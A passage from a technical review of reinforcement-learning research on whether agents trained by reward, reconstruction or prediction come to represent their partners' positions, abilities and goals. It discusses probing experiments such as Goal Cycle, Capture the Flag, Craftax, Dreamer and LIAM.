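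However, under the theory, even the agent without influence has some reason to represent its partner's speed. A faster partner means more soup whatever the agent does, so a value function predicts reward better if it uses that speed. If the value function shared a hidden state with the policy, as is common, this incentive must have been too weak to make up for the lack of influence.

Training can't have rewarded the single-partner agent for telling partners apart, yet its hidden state revealed their speeds to some extent. This is probably because an agent has to keep track of the pot and the plates, which change faster when the partner is fast. So only the amount by which the first agent's accuracy exceeds that of the other two is evidence that reward produced a partner model.

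Two features of the experiment make that gap harder to interpret. First, according to the appendix, the partner of the agent without influence switched tasks halfway through. Before the switch, this agent had seen its partner do only one task, so a probe was unlikely to find the partner's speed at the other. Second, each agent produced its own episodes, and an agent that assigns tasks can try its partner at both. Its hidden state may also contain its own decision about who should do what. If it usually gives the partner the task the partner does faster, a probe can predict the partner's speeds from that decision.

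*When Does Reward Teach State?* addresses a similar problem by adding a second probe on episodes of random play, which separates what a network represents from the situations its own behaviour leads to. Running all three cooking networks on the same recorded games would do much the same here. Comparing more networks would also help. For the agents whose training runs are listed in the appendix, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained five networks per kitchen and kept the one with the highest reward, so chance variation in training could explain some of the difference between conditions.

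Even with influence and variety, partner modelling depended on a rather narrow setting, in which the learning agent had a fixed waiting time of 2. A faster agent settled on a strategy that ignored its partner, presumably because it could do most of the work alone, and a slower one struggled to learn a good strategy at all.

The paper also reports on "blind" agents, which could observe only their own position, their orientation and what they were holding. Their partners prepared ingredients with varying amounts of random behaviour. Blind agents trained with many partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode on average, compared with 5.8 for a recurrent agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for an agent without memory. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude from these soup counts that the blind agents developed internal representations of their partners. The appendix gives more details of the partners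 but no decoding results. A blind agent could also do well with a simple habit that memory would help with, such as fetching onions itself whenever soup takes too long to appear.

### Flags and towers

Two larger systems learned to play team video games. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in teams of two, using only the screen image and game points. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the agent had recently seen its teammate, and applied each question to five moments from the recent past to the near future. Using 4.5 million game situations, they trained linear probes to predict the answers to these 200 questions from the agent's hidden state.

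Most of what the agents learned about their teammates concerned flags. One neuron was active when the agent's teammate was carrying the flag and inactive otherwise. After about 45,000 games, this information was spread over many neurons, but by about 200,000 games a single neuron was enough. The agents learned about bases and flags first and about their teammates' situation later. Jaderberg and colleagues established this order by probing the network at several points in training. They also probed an untrained copy, a baseline missing from the landmark and cooking studies.

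The researchers write that these concepts emerged "purely through RL-based training". That is true if reinforcement learning includes auxiliary losses, but the agents weren't trained on reward alone. They also had auxiliary losses for predicting reward and for learning to control the pixels on the screen. Each agent had an internal reward that gave its own weights to 13 kinds of event, rather than simply rewarding the result of the game. The researchers evolved these weights by letting weaker agents copy stronger ones with small changes.

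Two of the 13 events were a teammate picking up the flag and a teammate capturing it. An agent rewarded when its teammate captures a flag can predict its reward better if it knows the teammate is carrying one. Both the value loss and the reward-prediction loss would then favour a neuron like the one Jaderberg and colleagues found. Flag status also appears on the player's screen. The researchers traced which pixels most affected a similar neuron, which responded when an opponent held a flag. At first, the pixels showing the opponent with the flag had the most effect. A moment later, after someone had tagged the opponent and the flag had gone back, the pixels in the on-screen display did. These neurons track who has a flag, but they don't show that the agent represented what anyone was going to do with it.

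Research on the other system comes closer to decoding intentions. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) studied OpenAI's Dota 2 program in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*. In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. The program learned with a policy-gradient method by playing against present and past versions of itself. The researchers trained small neural networks to predict from the program's hidden state how soon certain events would happen, including the enemy destroying one of the program's buildings.

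Numbered versions of the program were saved during training. Predictions of its own team's successes were most accurate at about version 10,000, while predictions of the enemy's successes kept improving through the final version, number 56,000. It seems plausible that a program learns to carry out its own plans fairly early and keeps learning to anticipate its opponents for much longer.

But whether a tower falls depends on both sides. A hidden state that recorded only how badly defended each tower was would make its fall fairly predictable, without any information about the enemy's plans. Raiman and colleagues also used decoders with several layers, which can compute more from the hidden state than a linear probe can. And because the opponents were versions of the same program, they all had the same goal, to win, which the program could treat as a fixed fact about its world.

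### Shortcuts

Aru and colleagues give a general reason to distrust results of this kind. If a simple rule gets the reward without any inference about another mind, an agent trained only to get reward may well learn that rule. They call such rules shortcuts and suggest possible ones for several tasks. In repeated games of cooperation and betrayal, for example, an agent can do well by copying its opponent's last move.

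*Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) describes a subordinate agent that learned to take food only when a dominant agent couldn't see it, as in well-known experiments with chimpanzees. People might do this by imagining what the dominant agent sees, but an agent needs only a rule that combines the dominant agent's position, the direction it faces and the food's location.

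It isn't obvious that this rule is a shortcut. In an open field, what an agent can see depends only on where it stands and which way it faces, so a network that applies the rule correctly has computed what the other agent sees. The rule can fail in new situations, such as when a wall blocks the view. Similarly, "teammates go to the nearest landmark" is a good theory of one's teammates until one of them walks past the nearest landmark to reach another.

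Matiisen and colleagues also tested their agents with partners that always went to a fixed landmark, even when another was nearer. They measured only success in those games and ran the probes only with familiar teammates, but the probes could easily be run in those games too. If the probe's prediction was the nearest landmark while the partner was still setting off towards a distant one, the agent would be using the layout. The shuffled agents' 40% success rate with these partners doesn't show whether they use the layout, because a guess based on the nearest landmark becomes correct as the partner approaches its goal.

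This objection applies less to the cooking study, since a partner's speed isn't visible in the layout at the start of an episode, and agents without memory did worse. The study is still limited because it concerns a partner's speed rather than what the partner wants.

Children first grasp that people want different things, and only later that people believe different things. Aru and colleagues, who describe this order, expect the first stage to be relatively easy for neural networks as well, because desires show in behaviour, though the example of the shopper at the two stalls shows that they don't always. Even so, researchers working on reward-trained agents have studied perspectives, plans and abilities, but hardly any have studied desires, which children understand first.

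### Co-players who want different things

A test of whether reward alone produces a concept of what other agents want would need co-players with different reward functions, and an agent whose own reward depends on telling them apart. Researchers would then probe the agent's hidden state for the difference between the co-players' reward functions. No study seems to have done all of this, although the literature is scattered enough that one could have gone unnoticed.

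The closest example is *Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022), which put four Crewmates and one Impostor on a spaceship in a game of hidden roles. Crewmates earned reward for collecting fuel, and the Impostor earned it for freezing Crewmates with a beam. The Crewmates didn't know who the Impostor was but could win by voting the Impostor out, so it helped them to work out what each player wanted.

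Kopparapu and colleagues' main agent can't show whether reward alone teaches an agent to represent other players' roles, because they also gave it an auxiliary loss for predicting each player's role from its hidden state, with the true roles as labels. They trained a simpler agent without this loss, but it still had a predictive loss that taught its hidden state to tell nearby moments apart, and they don't report probing it for roles. Even a successful probe would have been ambiguous, because the same network played the Impostor in every game and a Crewmate could have learned to recognise that particular player's habits. Showing anything more would require a test with unfamiliar Impostors.

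In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), DeepMind trained agents on a huge range of games in a simulated 3D world called XLand. Each player was told only its own goal. The agents also had an auxiliary loss for predicting whether conditions relevant to that goal currently held. In one test, an agent could use either of two spheres, but its co-player wanted one of them for something else. As training went on, agents increasingly chose the sphere their co-player didn't want, even though this didn't necessarily earn them more reward.

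Another XLand test gives weaker evidence that the agent understood what its co-player wanted. The agent scored by holding a sphere whose colour the co-player's sphere didn't beat, and the co-player always wanted only the yellow sphere. The more fully trained agent noticed the co-player holding the yellow sphere and stole it rather than looking for the purple sphere, which beats yellow. Stealing the sphere only required seeing what the co-player was holding. An agent that understood what its co-player always wanted might have gone for purple from the start, though the test can't rule out that the agent understood this and preferred to steal.

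*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) also concerns players with opposed aims, in the games Avalon and Werewolf. Reinforcement training made several language models better at identifying the hidden team. But the researchers trained the models on this task directly and scored their answers, not their activations, so we can't infer what a model would come to represent if it were rewarded only for winning.

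The Capture the Flag experiment may have come closest to testing whether agents represent what others want. Each of the 30 agents had its own evolved reward weights for the 13 events, so one could be rewarded more for tagging opponents and another for picking up flags. The agents played in constantly changing teams, and the researchers had every agent's reward weights. They could have used these as labels to probe for each player's goals in its teammates' hidden states, but the 200 questions that Jaderberg and colleagues asked were all about the state of the game.

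## Reward, reconstruction and prediction compared in the same agent

Probing a single trained agent can't show which part of its training produced what the probe finds. The Capture the Flag agents, for instance, were trained with several losses at once. A better test is to train the same network several times, changing only the loss. A few experiments have roughly done this for reward alone, reconstruction and prediction. But those that included other agents measured only how well the learner performed, and those that examined the network's internals tested for representations of objects and places, not of what other agents want.

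### Learning from experts in Goal Cycle

Ndousse and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, in a game called Goal Cycle. Three goal tiles lie on a 13-by-13 grid, in new positions each episode. An agent gets 1 point for the first goal it reaches and 1 for every later goal it reaches in the right order. It loses 1.5 points for a wrong one. Nothing on the grid shows the order, so after the first goal an agent has to guess between two tiles, and the guess is worth

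0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1.5) = −0.25

points on average. A skilled player accepts this small loss, because one guess reveals the order and every goal after that can score. A beginner that can't yet use the information just loses points, and learns to stop after one goal.

The novice shares the grid with two experts that play for their own points and have no incentive to teach. An agent's colour shifts from red to blue as it scores and goes back to red when it makes a mistake, so the novice can tell which agents are doing well.

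The novices all had the same network, with a memory layer of 192 units, and learned with the same policy-gradient method, PPO. One version had no extra loss. The other two had an extra branch that produced an image from the memory layer's output and the novice's action. The reconstruction loss compared this image with the current frame, and the prediction loss compared it with the next one.

Ndousse and colleagues trained each version five times from different random seeds. Without an extra loss, all five novices stopped after one goal, for a return of 1. This fits the argument that a demonstration doesn't change a policy network's weights until reward arrives. Agents that had the prediction loss but trained alone also got stuck at 1. With either extra loss, some novices trained among experts reached the experts' level and others learned nothing, so the averages don't mean much.

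It is less clear which of the two losses worked better. In the main text, Ndousse and colleagues report that prediction beat reconstruction and that most of the prediction runs outscored the experts. But according to the caption under the learning curves, four of the five reconstruction runs outscored the experts. The appendix also uses the reconstruction label for agents it describes as having the next-state loss, so the four runs in the caption were probably mislabeled prediction runs.

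Even on that reading, five runs are too few to rank the two losses. If prediction succeeded in four runs and reconstruction in two, a lead at least that large would still occur by chance about 26% of the time with equally good losses. The comparison with reward alone is four successes against none, which would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. So there is decent evidence that an extra loss helps, but much weaker evidence that prediction is the better one to add.

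The successful novices outscored the experts by waiting while an expert worked out the order of the goal tiles and took the penalties, and then following it. A novice using this strategy has to represent where the expert is, whether it is blue, and perhaps which goals it has visited. It doesn't have to represent what the expert wants, because every agent in the game has the same reward function. Ndousse and colleagues also say that their novices don't need to infer it. The hidden variable in Goal Cycle is the order of the tiles, a fact about the world that the expert's route reveals. They didn't probe the networks either, so they measured how well novices learn from experts but didn't test whether novices form any concept of them.

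The success of the reconstruction agents suggests that the beginners may mainly have lacked features for the expert's position and colour. Reconstructing the current frame requires those features, but it doesn't require predicting the expert's moves. Once either loss had supplied the features, the agents could perhaps learn the rest from reward. Only an advantage of prediction over reconstruction would suggest that the agents model the expert's behaviour, and that advantage is uncertain.

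A predictive loss can also help for reasons unrelated to other agents. *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain* (2023) reports that such losses improve and stabilise reinforcement learning in general. This general benefit can't fully explain the results in Goal Cycle, since the solo agents had the prediction loss and still failed.

### New maps and new experts

Ndousse and colleagues then moved the agents, without further training, to three unfamiliar environments with new experts. One was Goal Cycle with four goals, which has six possible cycles instead of two. A blind guess there loses about 0.67 points. The other two were a set of four rooms and a maze, each with a single goal hidden behind walls.

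Novices trained with the prediction loss among experts did well in all three. They easily beat agents that had trained alone, and sometimes beat the experts they had learned from. Those experts got large negative scores with four goals because they visited tiles in the wrong order.

This is good evidence that the novices had learned something more general than the habits of two particular experts. But the comparison isolates the effect of training alongside experts, not the effect of the prediction loss, because the solo learners and the original experts had that loss too. Ndousse and colleagues don't discuss how the reconstruction agents did in the new environments.

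They also tested one other objective, training a network to imitate the experts with the loss −log π(a_expert | s), where s is what the expert saw and a_expert is what it did. This loss also trains the network to predict another agent, and does so more directly than forecasting the next frame. But in all three environments the imitators did worse than the original experts. Because the network sees what the expert saw, it can predict the expert's actions by learning to act like the expert, without learning anything about watching another agent.

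The reward still mattered when agents also trained on a predictive loss. When Ndousse and colleagues removed the penalty for wrong goals, agents learned to solve the task by themselves, and with four goals they performed much like the three-goal experts. Their networks may still have represented the experts, since removing the penalty doesn't make the next frame any easier to predict. A probe could have shown whether the networks held that information but the policy didn't use it.

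### No benefit in a larger world

Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, tried the same idea in Multi-Agent Craftax, a simplified two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Agents gather materials, craft tools and fight monsters, and they get a point the first time they complete each of 22 achievements in an episode. A new agent learned alongside pre-trained experts, with or without an extra loss modelled on the one from Goal Cycle. In the control condition, the experts were present but invisible to the learner. In another condition, they disappeared from its view after 50 steps.

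| Condition | Achievements per episode |
|---|---|
| Experts invisible | 15.44 ± 1.28 |
| Experts visible | 14.44 ± 1.37 |
| Experts visible, extra loss | 15.44 ± 1.35 |
| Experts visible for 50 steps | 14.68 ± 1.31 |
| Experts visible for 50 steps, extra loss | 15.12 ± 1.29 |
| The expert itself | 15.84 ± 1.78 |

Ye and colleagues summarised these numbers with a score for cultural transmission, which measures how much an agent gains from seeing an expert and how much of the gain survives once the expert is gone:

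CT = ½ · (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo)/E

A_full, A_half and A_solo are the learner's scores when the expert is visible throughout, for 50 steps and never, respectively. E is the expert's score. The table gives −0.056 without the extra loss and −0.010 with it, each with an error of about 0.08. (The running text labels these correctly, but the table's caption swaps them.) Both values are indistinguishable from zero, so the learners gained nothing measurable from seeing an expert.

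This result is weak evidence against the Goal Cycle finding, because the experiment could hardly have come out positive. The expert got only 0.4 more achievements than an agent that never saw it. A learner that copied the expert perfectly and remembered everything afterwards would have had a transmission score of 0.4/15.84 ≈ 0.025, well within the error. In Goal Cycle, by contrast, the solo agents were stuck at one point and the experts weren't.

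Several other things differed as well. Ye and colleagues' explanation is that their agents drifted apart, and an agent can't learn from an expert it can't see. When the researchers rewarded agents for staying close, they did, but they scored worse, presumably because following another agent leaves less time for exploring and gathering. The penalty for mistakes was also smaller than in Goal Cycle, where the steep penalty made watching the expert worthwhile.

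The losses also differed somewhat. In Goal Cycle, the network predicted the whole next frame, of which the expert was only one part. Ye and colleagues found that making an agent predict its own surroundings as well had a large effect on performance, so in the expert experiments the loss covered only the other players' data, such as their positions and inventories. Most of their experiments also used a symbolic description of the world instead of an image. If the extra losses in Goal Cycle helped mainly by teaching novices to pick out experts among the pixels, such losses would add little when the input is symbolic.

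The loss didn't raise the score, but it did train the network to predict something about other players. In an example from Ye and colleagues, the network predicts that another player will appear further to the right after the agent moves left, and that this player is likely to move left or down. These are predictions of position and next move, the two easiest things to know about another agent.

The agents benefited from one another's work without needing to model one another. When an agent used a crafting table, another agent had built it more than 90% of the time. The control condition already included this benefit, because its invisible expert also left tables behind.

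### Questions about a room

The strongest evidence that the choice of loss changes what a network represents comes from an experiment without other agents. In *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) put an agent in a simulated L-shaped room with objects of 50 kinds in 10 colours. The agent earned a point the first time it visited each object, and once it had visited them all, it could earn points for them again. The reward did not depend on what the objects were.

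One version of the agent trained on this reward alone. The other two each had an extra loss for predicting several steps ahead, given the actions the agent was going to take:

- CPC|A, a contrastive loss, trains the network to tell the real future observation apart from observations taken from other episodes.
- SimCore trains the network to generate the future image itself, pixel by pixel.

After each episode, a separate network received the agent's hidden state and a question in English, such as "What shape is the blue object?", and had to answer in one word. Das and colleagues blocked this network's gradients from reaching the agent, so the questions couldn't influence what the agent learned. They also ran a question-only baseline, in which the agent saw blank images, and an upper bound, in which they let the gradients through and so trained the agent to answer the questions.

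| Agent | All questions | Shape | Colour | Counting by colour | Colour of a neighbouring object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 29% | 4% | 10% | 24% | 9% |
| Reward alone | 31% | 4% | 10% | 38% | 9% |
| Reward + CPC\|A | 32% | 6% | 8% | 39% | 10% |
| Reward + SimCore | 60% | 72% | 81% | 57% | 59% |
| Trained on the questions | 63% | 96% | 81% | 57% | 72% |

All the agents that could see learned to explore well and visited every object more than once. Yet an agent trained on reward alone could finish an episode with no decodable information about the objects' shapes or colours. It clearly beat the question-only baseline on just one kind of question, counting. That makes some sense, because the number of objects in the room, unlike their colours, affects how much reward is left to collect.

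Das and colleagues tested whether the agents held the information in a form too complex for their decoder to read. Adding layers to the decoder, up to 12, improved the answers from the SimCore agent, but no decoder of any depth they tried worked for the reward-only agent. They also left some combinations of colour and shape out of the decoder's training. When the answer was one of these combinations, the decoder still answered questions about the SimCore agent's rooms well above chance, which suggests that it wasn't just memorising pairs. The three agents also ranked in the same order in a second simulated environment with the same settings.

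The failure of CPC|A may be the most relevant result for whether agents learn what others want. CPC|A is a predictive loss, and it helped the agent explore, but the agent's hidden state was no more informative about the objects than that of the reward-only agent. This is likely because telling the true future apart from a scene in a different episode is easier than generating that future. The network can use any cue that identifies the room and ignore the rest. What an agent has to predict, and how wrong it can be without penalty, therefore matter as much as whether it learns by prediction.

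The objects stayed put unless the agent moved them, so SimCore could predict what the agent would see after turning round largely by remembering what it had seen there before. But a network would have to infer a partner's preference from a series of choices, and none of Das and colleagues' questions tested for that kind of inference.

### A position code that depended on its own label

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied agents that forage for food and water and avoid predators on a 96-by-96 grid. The agents see only a small window around themselves. Reward depends on keeping health, food, water and energy above half of their maximum. The researchers decoded an agent's own position relative to its starting point from its hidden state, with above-chance accuracy up to 50–100 steps into the past and future.

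They describe this as a sign of memory and planning that emerged in an agent without an explicit model of the world. But the agent also had an auxiliary loss for predicting its current position, with the true position as the label:

L_aux = E[‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖²]

When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed this loss, decoding fell to chance, so the reward alone hadn't produced a position code that a linear decoder could read. Decoding the agent's position at other times goes somewhat beyond the label, but an agent can't get far in a few dozen steps, so its current position already greatly narrows down where it could be at those times.

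The loss here trains the agent on the same fact that the researchers later decoded, rather than on reconstructing its observations or predicting future ones. The ablation is still useful because it shows how easy it is to credit reward with a concept that came from another source.

The ablation also shows that behaviour can reveal little about representation. Removing the position loss hardly changed the agents' movement patterns and lowered their performance only in large arenas, so watching the agents in a small arena wouldn't have shown which of them had a readable position code. However, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, unlike Das and colleagues, used only a linear decoder, so the agents trained on reward alone may have kept track of their position in a format that the decoder couldn't read.

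### Switching off gradients in Dreamer

Another way to compare objectives is to leave all of them in place and stop some of them from shaping the representation. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment and then practises inside it. At each step the model carries a memory hₜ and encodes the current frame xₜ as a code zₜ. Leaving out some weights and a term for whether the episode continues, the model's loss is

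L = −ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) + KL[ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ]

The first term trains the model to reconstruct the frame, and the second trains it to predict the reward. The third measures how much the code the model computes after receiving the frame differs from the code it predicted beforehand.

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025, journal version) tested two variants of the agent on 14 tasks. One blocked the gradients from reconstruction before they reached the representation, and the other blocked the gradients from reward and value prediction. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) reports a similar result for an earlier version of the agent. Blocking the reward gradients made scores worse on 22 tasks, better on 15 and no different on 18, which is a small effect given that reward prediction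 is the only task-specific part of the model's loss.

The experiment left the third term, which is predictive, switched on, so the result doesn't show that reconstruction is better than prediction. With reconstruction also on, the code has to contain the frame and the memory has to anticipate the code, so the two terms together amount to predicting the next frame. Without the reconstruction gradients, the model can make its codes easy to anticipate by leaving information out, and only the reward and value gradients counteract this. The ablation is therefore closer to a comparison between predicting everything in the frame and predicting only what the reward requires.

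More recent work suggests that reconstructing pixels isn't essential. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) introduces Dreamer-CDP, a variant that replaces frame reconstruction with a predictive loss on internal representations. Earlier agents without reconstruction did worse on difficult benchmarks than agents with it, and Dreamer-CDP closes that gap.

Which loss works best may also depend on which other losses train the network. *When does Self-Prediction help?* analyses simplified linear networks and explains why predicting the network's own next hidden state works well when added to a reward-based loss, while reconstruction can give more useful features when used alone. That would fit Dreamer, whose representation gets most of its useful training from reconstruction. The analysis doesn't establish how the losses rank in Goal Cycle, because the novices there predicted frames rather than hidden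 states.

The Dreamer results are all task scores. A score can fall because the representation fails to encode a wall, an enemy or the agent's own speed, and nobody decoded the representations to find out which. The results are therefore evidence that reward gradients are poor at training general-purpose features, but they give very little information about features that represent other agents.

### From objects to wants

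Predictive losses helped novices learn from experts, and one predictive loss made a network remember objects that a reward-only network ignored. It is therefore plausible that prediction would also make a network represent what its partner wants, but this argument has at least two gaps.

One difference is how much the agent can reduce its prediction error by representing objects or wants. An object in Das and colleagues' room fills a good part of the frame whenever the agent faces it. A want affects the frame only through where the other agent goes, and if that agent fills 0.4% of the image, as in the earlier example, a wrong guess about its next step adds very little error. In Goal Cycle, an expert filled one of the 49 tiles the novice saw, or about 2%, so forecasting the expert mattered more to the loss. This may be part of why the loss worked there. The loss in Craftax covered only other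 players, so errors about the scenery didn't count, but it didn't help the agents score.

The other gap is that no network in these experiments had to predict agents that wanted different things. All the experts in Goal Cycle wanted the same points, so a network could forecast each expert's moves from its position and the order of the tiles. Ndousse and colleagues list experts that pursue different goals from the novice as future work. The driving study by Jeon and colleagues compares the insides of networks trained by imitation and by reward, but it looks for where other cars will be rather than what their drivers want.

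The fruit game would be an easy way to close both gaps, and no one seems to have run a similar experiment. One could train six copies of the same recurrent network, using no extra loss, reconstruction or next-frame prediction, each with a reward that depends on either the partner's favourite or the unrelated switch. These six networks and an untrained one would then process the same recorded games. One could then train a probe to predict the favourite from each network's hidden state when the partner is back in the middle, where its position doesn't reveal the favourite.

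Even an ideal observer of this game identifies the partner's favourite only 80% of the time after two steps and about 90% after three. If the theory is right, the networks trained to predict should come close to those figures under either reward, provided they have enough capacity to represent the partner. With the unrelated reward, the networks trained on reward alone or with reconstruction should do no better than the untrained one. Swapping the positions of the two fruits between rounds would show whether the predictive networks had learned what the partner likes or only which way it tends to walk.

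## Auxiliary losses that predict other agents

Other agents fill so little of the picture that a network can predict most of the next frame without representing them, so several groups have added an auxiliary loss that covers only those agents. They choose some fact y about a co-player, attach a small extra output called a head to the agent's hidden state, and penalise the head when it gets the fact wrong:

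L_aux = D(g(hₜ), yₜ)

Here g is the head and D measures its error. Researchers usually discard the head after training, so the loss affects the final agent only by changing what the agent's hidden state encodes.

The choice of target y largely determines what an agent learns about its partner from this loss. If the agent only has to predict where its partner is, the loss doesn't train it to represent where the partner is heading, let alone why. Researchers have used a co-player's position, actions, observations, future reward and current goal as targets.

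### Position

In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) trained DeepMind agents to learn a route by watching an expert. Their game, GoalCycle3D, is a three-dimensional version of Goal Cycle with at least four goals. An agent gains 1 point for each goal it enters in the right order and loses 1 for a wrong one. With five goals, a random order is right one time in 12. A scripted expert visits the goals in the right order but repeatedly disappears during training, so the agent does best by both following the expert and remembering the route.

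The agent senses its surroundings with 196 rays, each of which reports what kind of object it hits and how far away that object is. The researchers added what they call an attention loss, using "attention" in the everyday sense. From the output of the agent's memory and its current action, a head estimates where the co-player is relative to the agent:

L_att = |x̂ₜ − xₜ| + |ŷₜ − yₜ| + |ẑₜ − zₜ|

The true position comes from a sensor that the agent's network never receives as input, and the loss is zero whenever the expert is away. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), reports that the attention loss had ten times the weight of the reinforcement learning loss, and that predicting the expert's present position worked better than predicting its past or future position. Because it predicts the present position, the attention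 loss is closer to a reconstruction loss than to a forecast, but it reconstructs the expert's position, not the whole scene.

Without the attention loss, the agents' average score over ten training runs in five-goal games was 0, the same as for agents without memory and agents that never met an expert. The agents that never met an expert had learned to avoid the goals altogether.

The agents trained without the attention loss also scored 0 on cultural transmission, the measure that Ye and colleagues later used in Craftax. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing earns as much as the expert while the expert is there, half as much if the expert leaves halfway, and nothing alone, so its transmission score is ½·1 + ½·½ = 0.75. With perfect memory, the score is close to 1. A score of 0 can mean either that the agent learned nothing from the expert or that it no longer needs one. In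 a simple four-goal world, one agent's score rose to 0.75 and then to nearly 1, but fell back towards 0 as the agent learned to find the order of the goals by experiment. The agents without the attention loss had not learned to do without the expert, since they earned no points.

Bhoopchand and colleagues also trained a probe to tell from the agent's memory whether the expert was present. The probe was accurate and relied on a few "social neurons" when the agent was trained with the attention loss, but without the loss its accuracy was low and no neuron stood out. This is one of the few direct tests of whether a loss aimed at another agent changes what a network represents, and the loss does seem to change it. But the probe decoded only the expert's presence, which is even easier to decode than its position.

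The comparison has the same weakness as the one in the cooking study. Each agent produced its own episodes, so some of the difference in accuracy may come from where the agents went. Unlike an agent that follows the expert, one that ignores it may wander far away, and a distant expert could fall between the rays, which are about 26° apart horizontally.

The researchers also replaced the social neurons' activations with random values, then did the same to all the other neurons instead. The social neurons were enough to tell whether the expert was present. However, the altered activations went into the probe and not back into the agent, so this experiment can't show whether the agent uses those neurons to follow anyone.

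They also found a "goal neuron", but its activity gives no information about what the expert wants. A goal in this game is a coloured sphere, and the neuron becomes active when the agent itself enters one, with or without the expert and even when the agent gets no reward for entering. The earlier version suggests that the neuron anticipates reward.

The agent's behaviour suggests a fairly shallow idea of the expert. When the expert demonstrated a wrong route, the agent followed it and kept repeating it after the expert had left. The agent receives its own reward as an input, so it could have noticed that it was losing points. Bhoopchand and colleagues point out that it trained only with near-perfect experts, and they suggest adding experts with different objectives. They leave open whether such training could produce theory of mind.

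### Actions

Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2019), in *Agent Modeling as Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to predict what the other agent does. Their loss over M steps is

L_AM = −(1/M) Σⱼ log p̂(aⱼ)

where p̂(aⱼ) is the probability that the head gave to the action the other agent actually took. The labels come from the record of play, and someone watching the board could write most of them down.

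In the simpler of the two designs tested, the agent's policy, value function and new head share the same layers. In the other, half of each later layer specialises in modelling the other agent, and that half's output multiplies the features the agent uses to choose its own actions.

One test was a carrying task, in which an agent and its teammate have to grip an object from both sides and move the same way. The teammate was either "hesitant", moving at random with a bias towards the object and then the goal, or "stubborn", with a preferred path. The other test was a small version of Pommerman, a game of bombs and mazes, against a rule-based opponent. In both games, agents with the extra loss eventually earned more reward than the same agent trained on reward alone. In Pommerman, they learned to trap the opponent in the path of the flames by blocking its way, which the reward-only agent never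 learned to do.

This trick depends on the opponent's next move but doesn't require any idea of what the opponent wants. Each agent trained with a single co-player whose policy never changed, so training could build that co-player's habits into the weights. The networks also had no memory and received only one picture of the board at a time, so they couldn't gather evidence about a partner over several moves, which the fruit game requires.

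Hernandez-Leal and colleagues examined the agent's internal representations only through a two-dimensional map of the last layer's activations, coloured by the agent's own estimate of its future reward. With the extra loss, the map had more distinct clusters, including one for positions in which the agent was about to win. They attribute this cluster to accurate prediction of the opponent's moves, but give no figure for that accuracy. The map shows how the agent sorts situations by how well it is doing.

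Giving a network its partner's actions as an input may help less than training it to predict them. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) compared transformer-based agents with and without their teammates' true actions as an input. The input prevented some of the worst failures on certain layouts, but returns stayed flat from one episode to the next, so the agents weren't adapting to their teammates.

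### The partner's observations

The method LIAM has a more demanding target, which is everything the partner currently sees and does. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built it from two networks. An encoder turns the agent's own past observations and actions into a summary zₜ. A decoder then tries to produce the partner's observation o′ₜ and action a′ₜ from that summary:

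L = (1/H) Σₜ [ ‖ô′ₜ − o′ₜ‖² − log p̂(a′ₜ | zₜ) ]

H is the length of the episode. The labels are the partner's observations and actions, which the agent can access only during training. After training, the agent needs only the encoder, whose summary goes into the policy along with the current observation. Papoudakis and colleagues blocked the reward gradients from reaching the encoder, so whatever the summary contains comes from the modelling loss. This makes LIAM easier to interpret than agents whose losses all train the same layers.

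Their most revealing test is a game in which two agents can exchange messages and move among three landmarks, coloured red, green and blue. Each agent has to reach the landmark that matches its own colour, but it can see only the other agent's colour. After ten steps, the decoder recovered the agent's own colour from the summary more than 90% of the time. In one episode, the agent first identified itself as blue and moved towards the blue landmark. After sending more messages and seeing how its partner reacted, it identified itself as red and turned round.

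So the agent had inferred something that its partner could see and it couldn't. This is closer to theory of mind than inferring a position, but it concerns what the partner knows, not what it wants. The hidden colour determines the agent's own target, while the partner's target follows from the partner's colour, which the agent sees directly.

The summary may also have encoded the partner's policy, which stays the same throughout an episode. Papoudakis and colleagues trained each agent with ten partner policies that used different messages for the same colours, so a network that identifies the policy can interpret its partner better. In a two-dimensional map of the summaries, episodes with the same policy tended to lie close together, although each policy appeared in several clusters. The encoder had no labels identifying the policies. We would expect this grouping if predicting many separate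 moments pushes a network to represent their common cause. However, this map is much weaker evidence than a probe tested on new partners, and the partners in this game differed in their signals, not their aims. Giving the ten partners different preferences could turn the experiment into a test of whether the network represents wants.

In the ablations, variants that reconstructed only the partner's observations, or only its actions, earned clearly less than the full method. The worst variant tested general prediction by replacing the partner's data with the agent's own next observation and action. This makes sense because the agent's colour never appears in its own observations, so a network can predict them fairly well without knowing the colour. Predicting the partner's data instead of the agent's own matters when the partner sees what the agent needs to know, which is always the case in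 this game.

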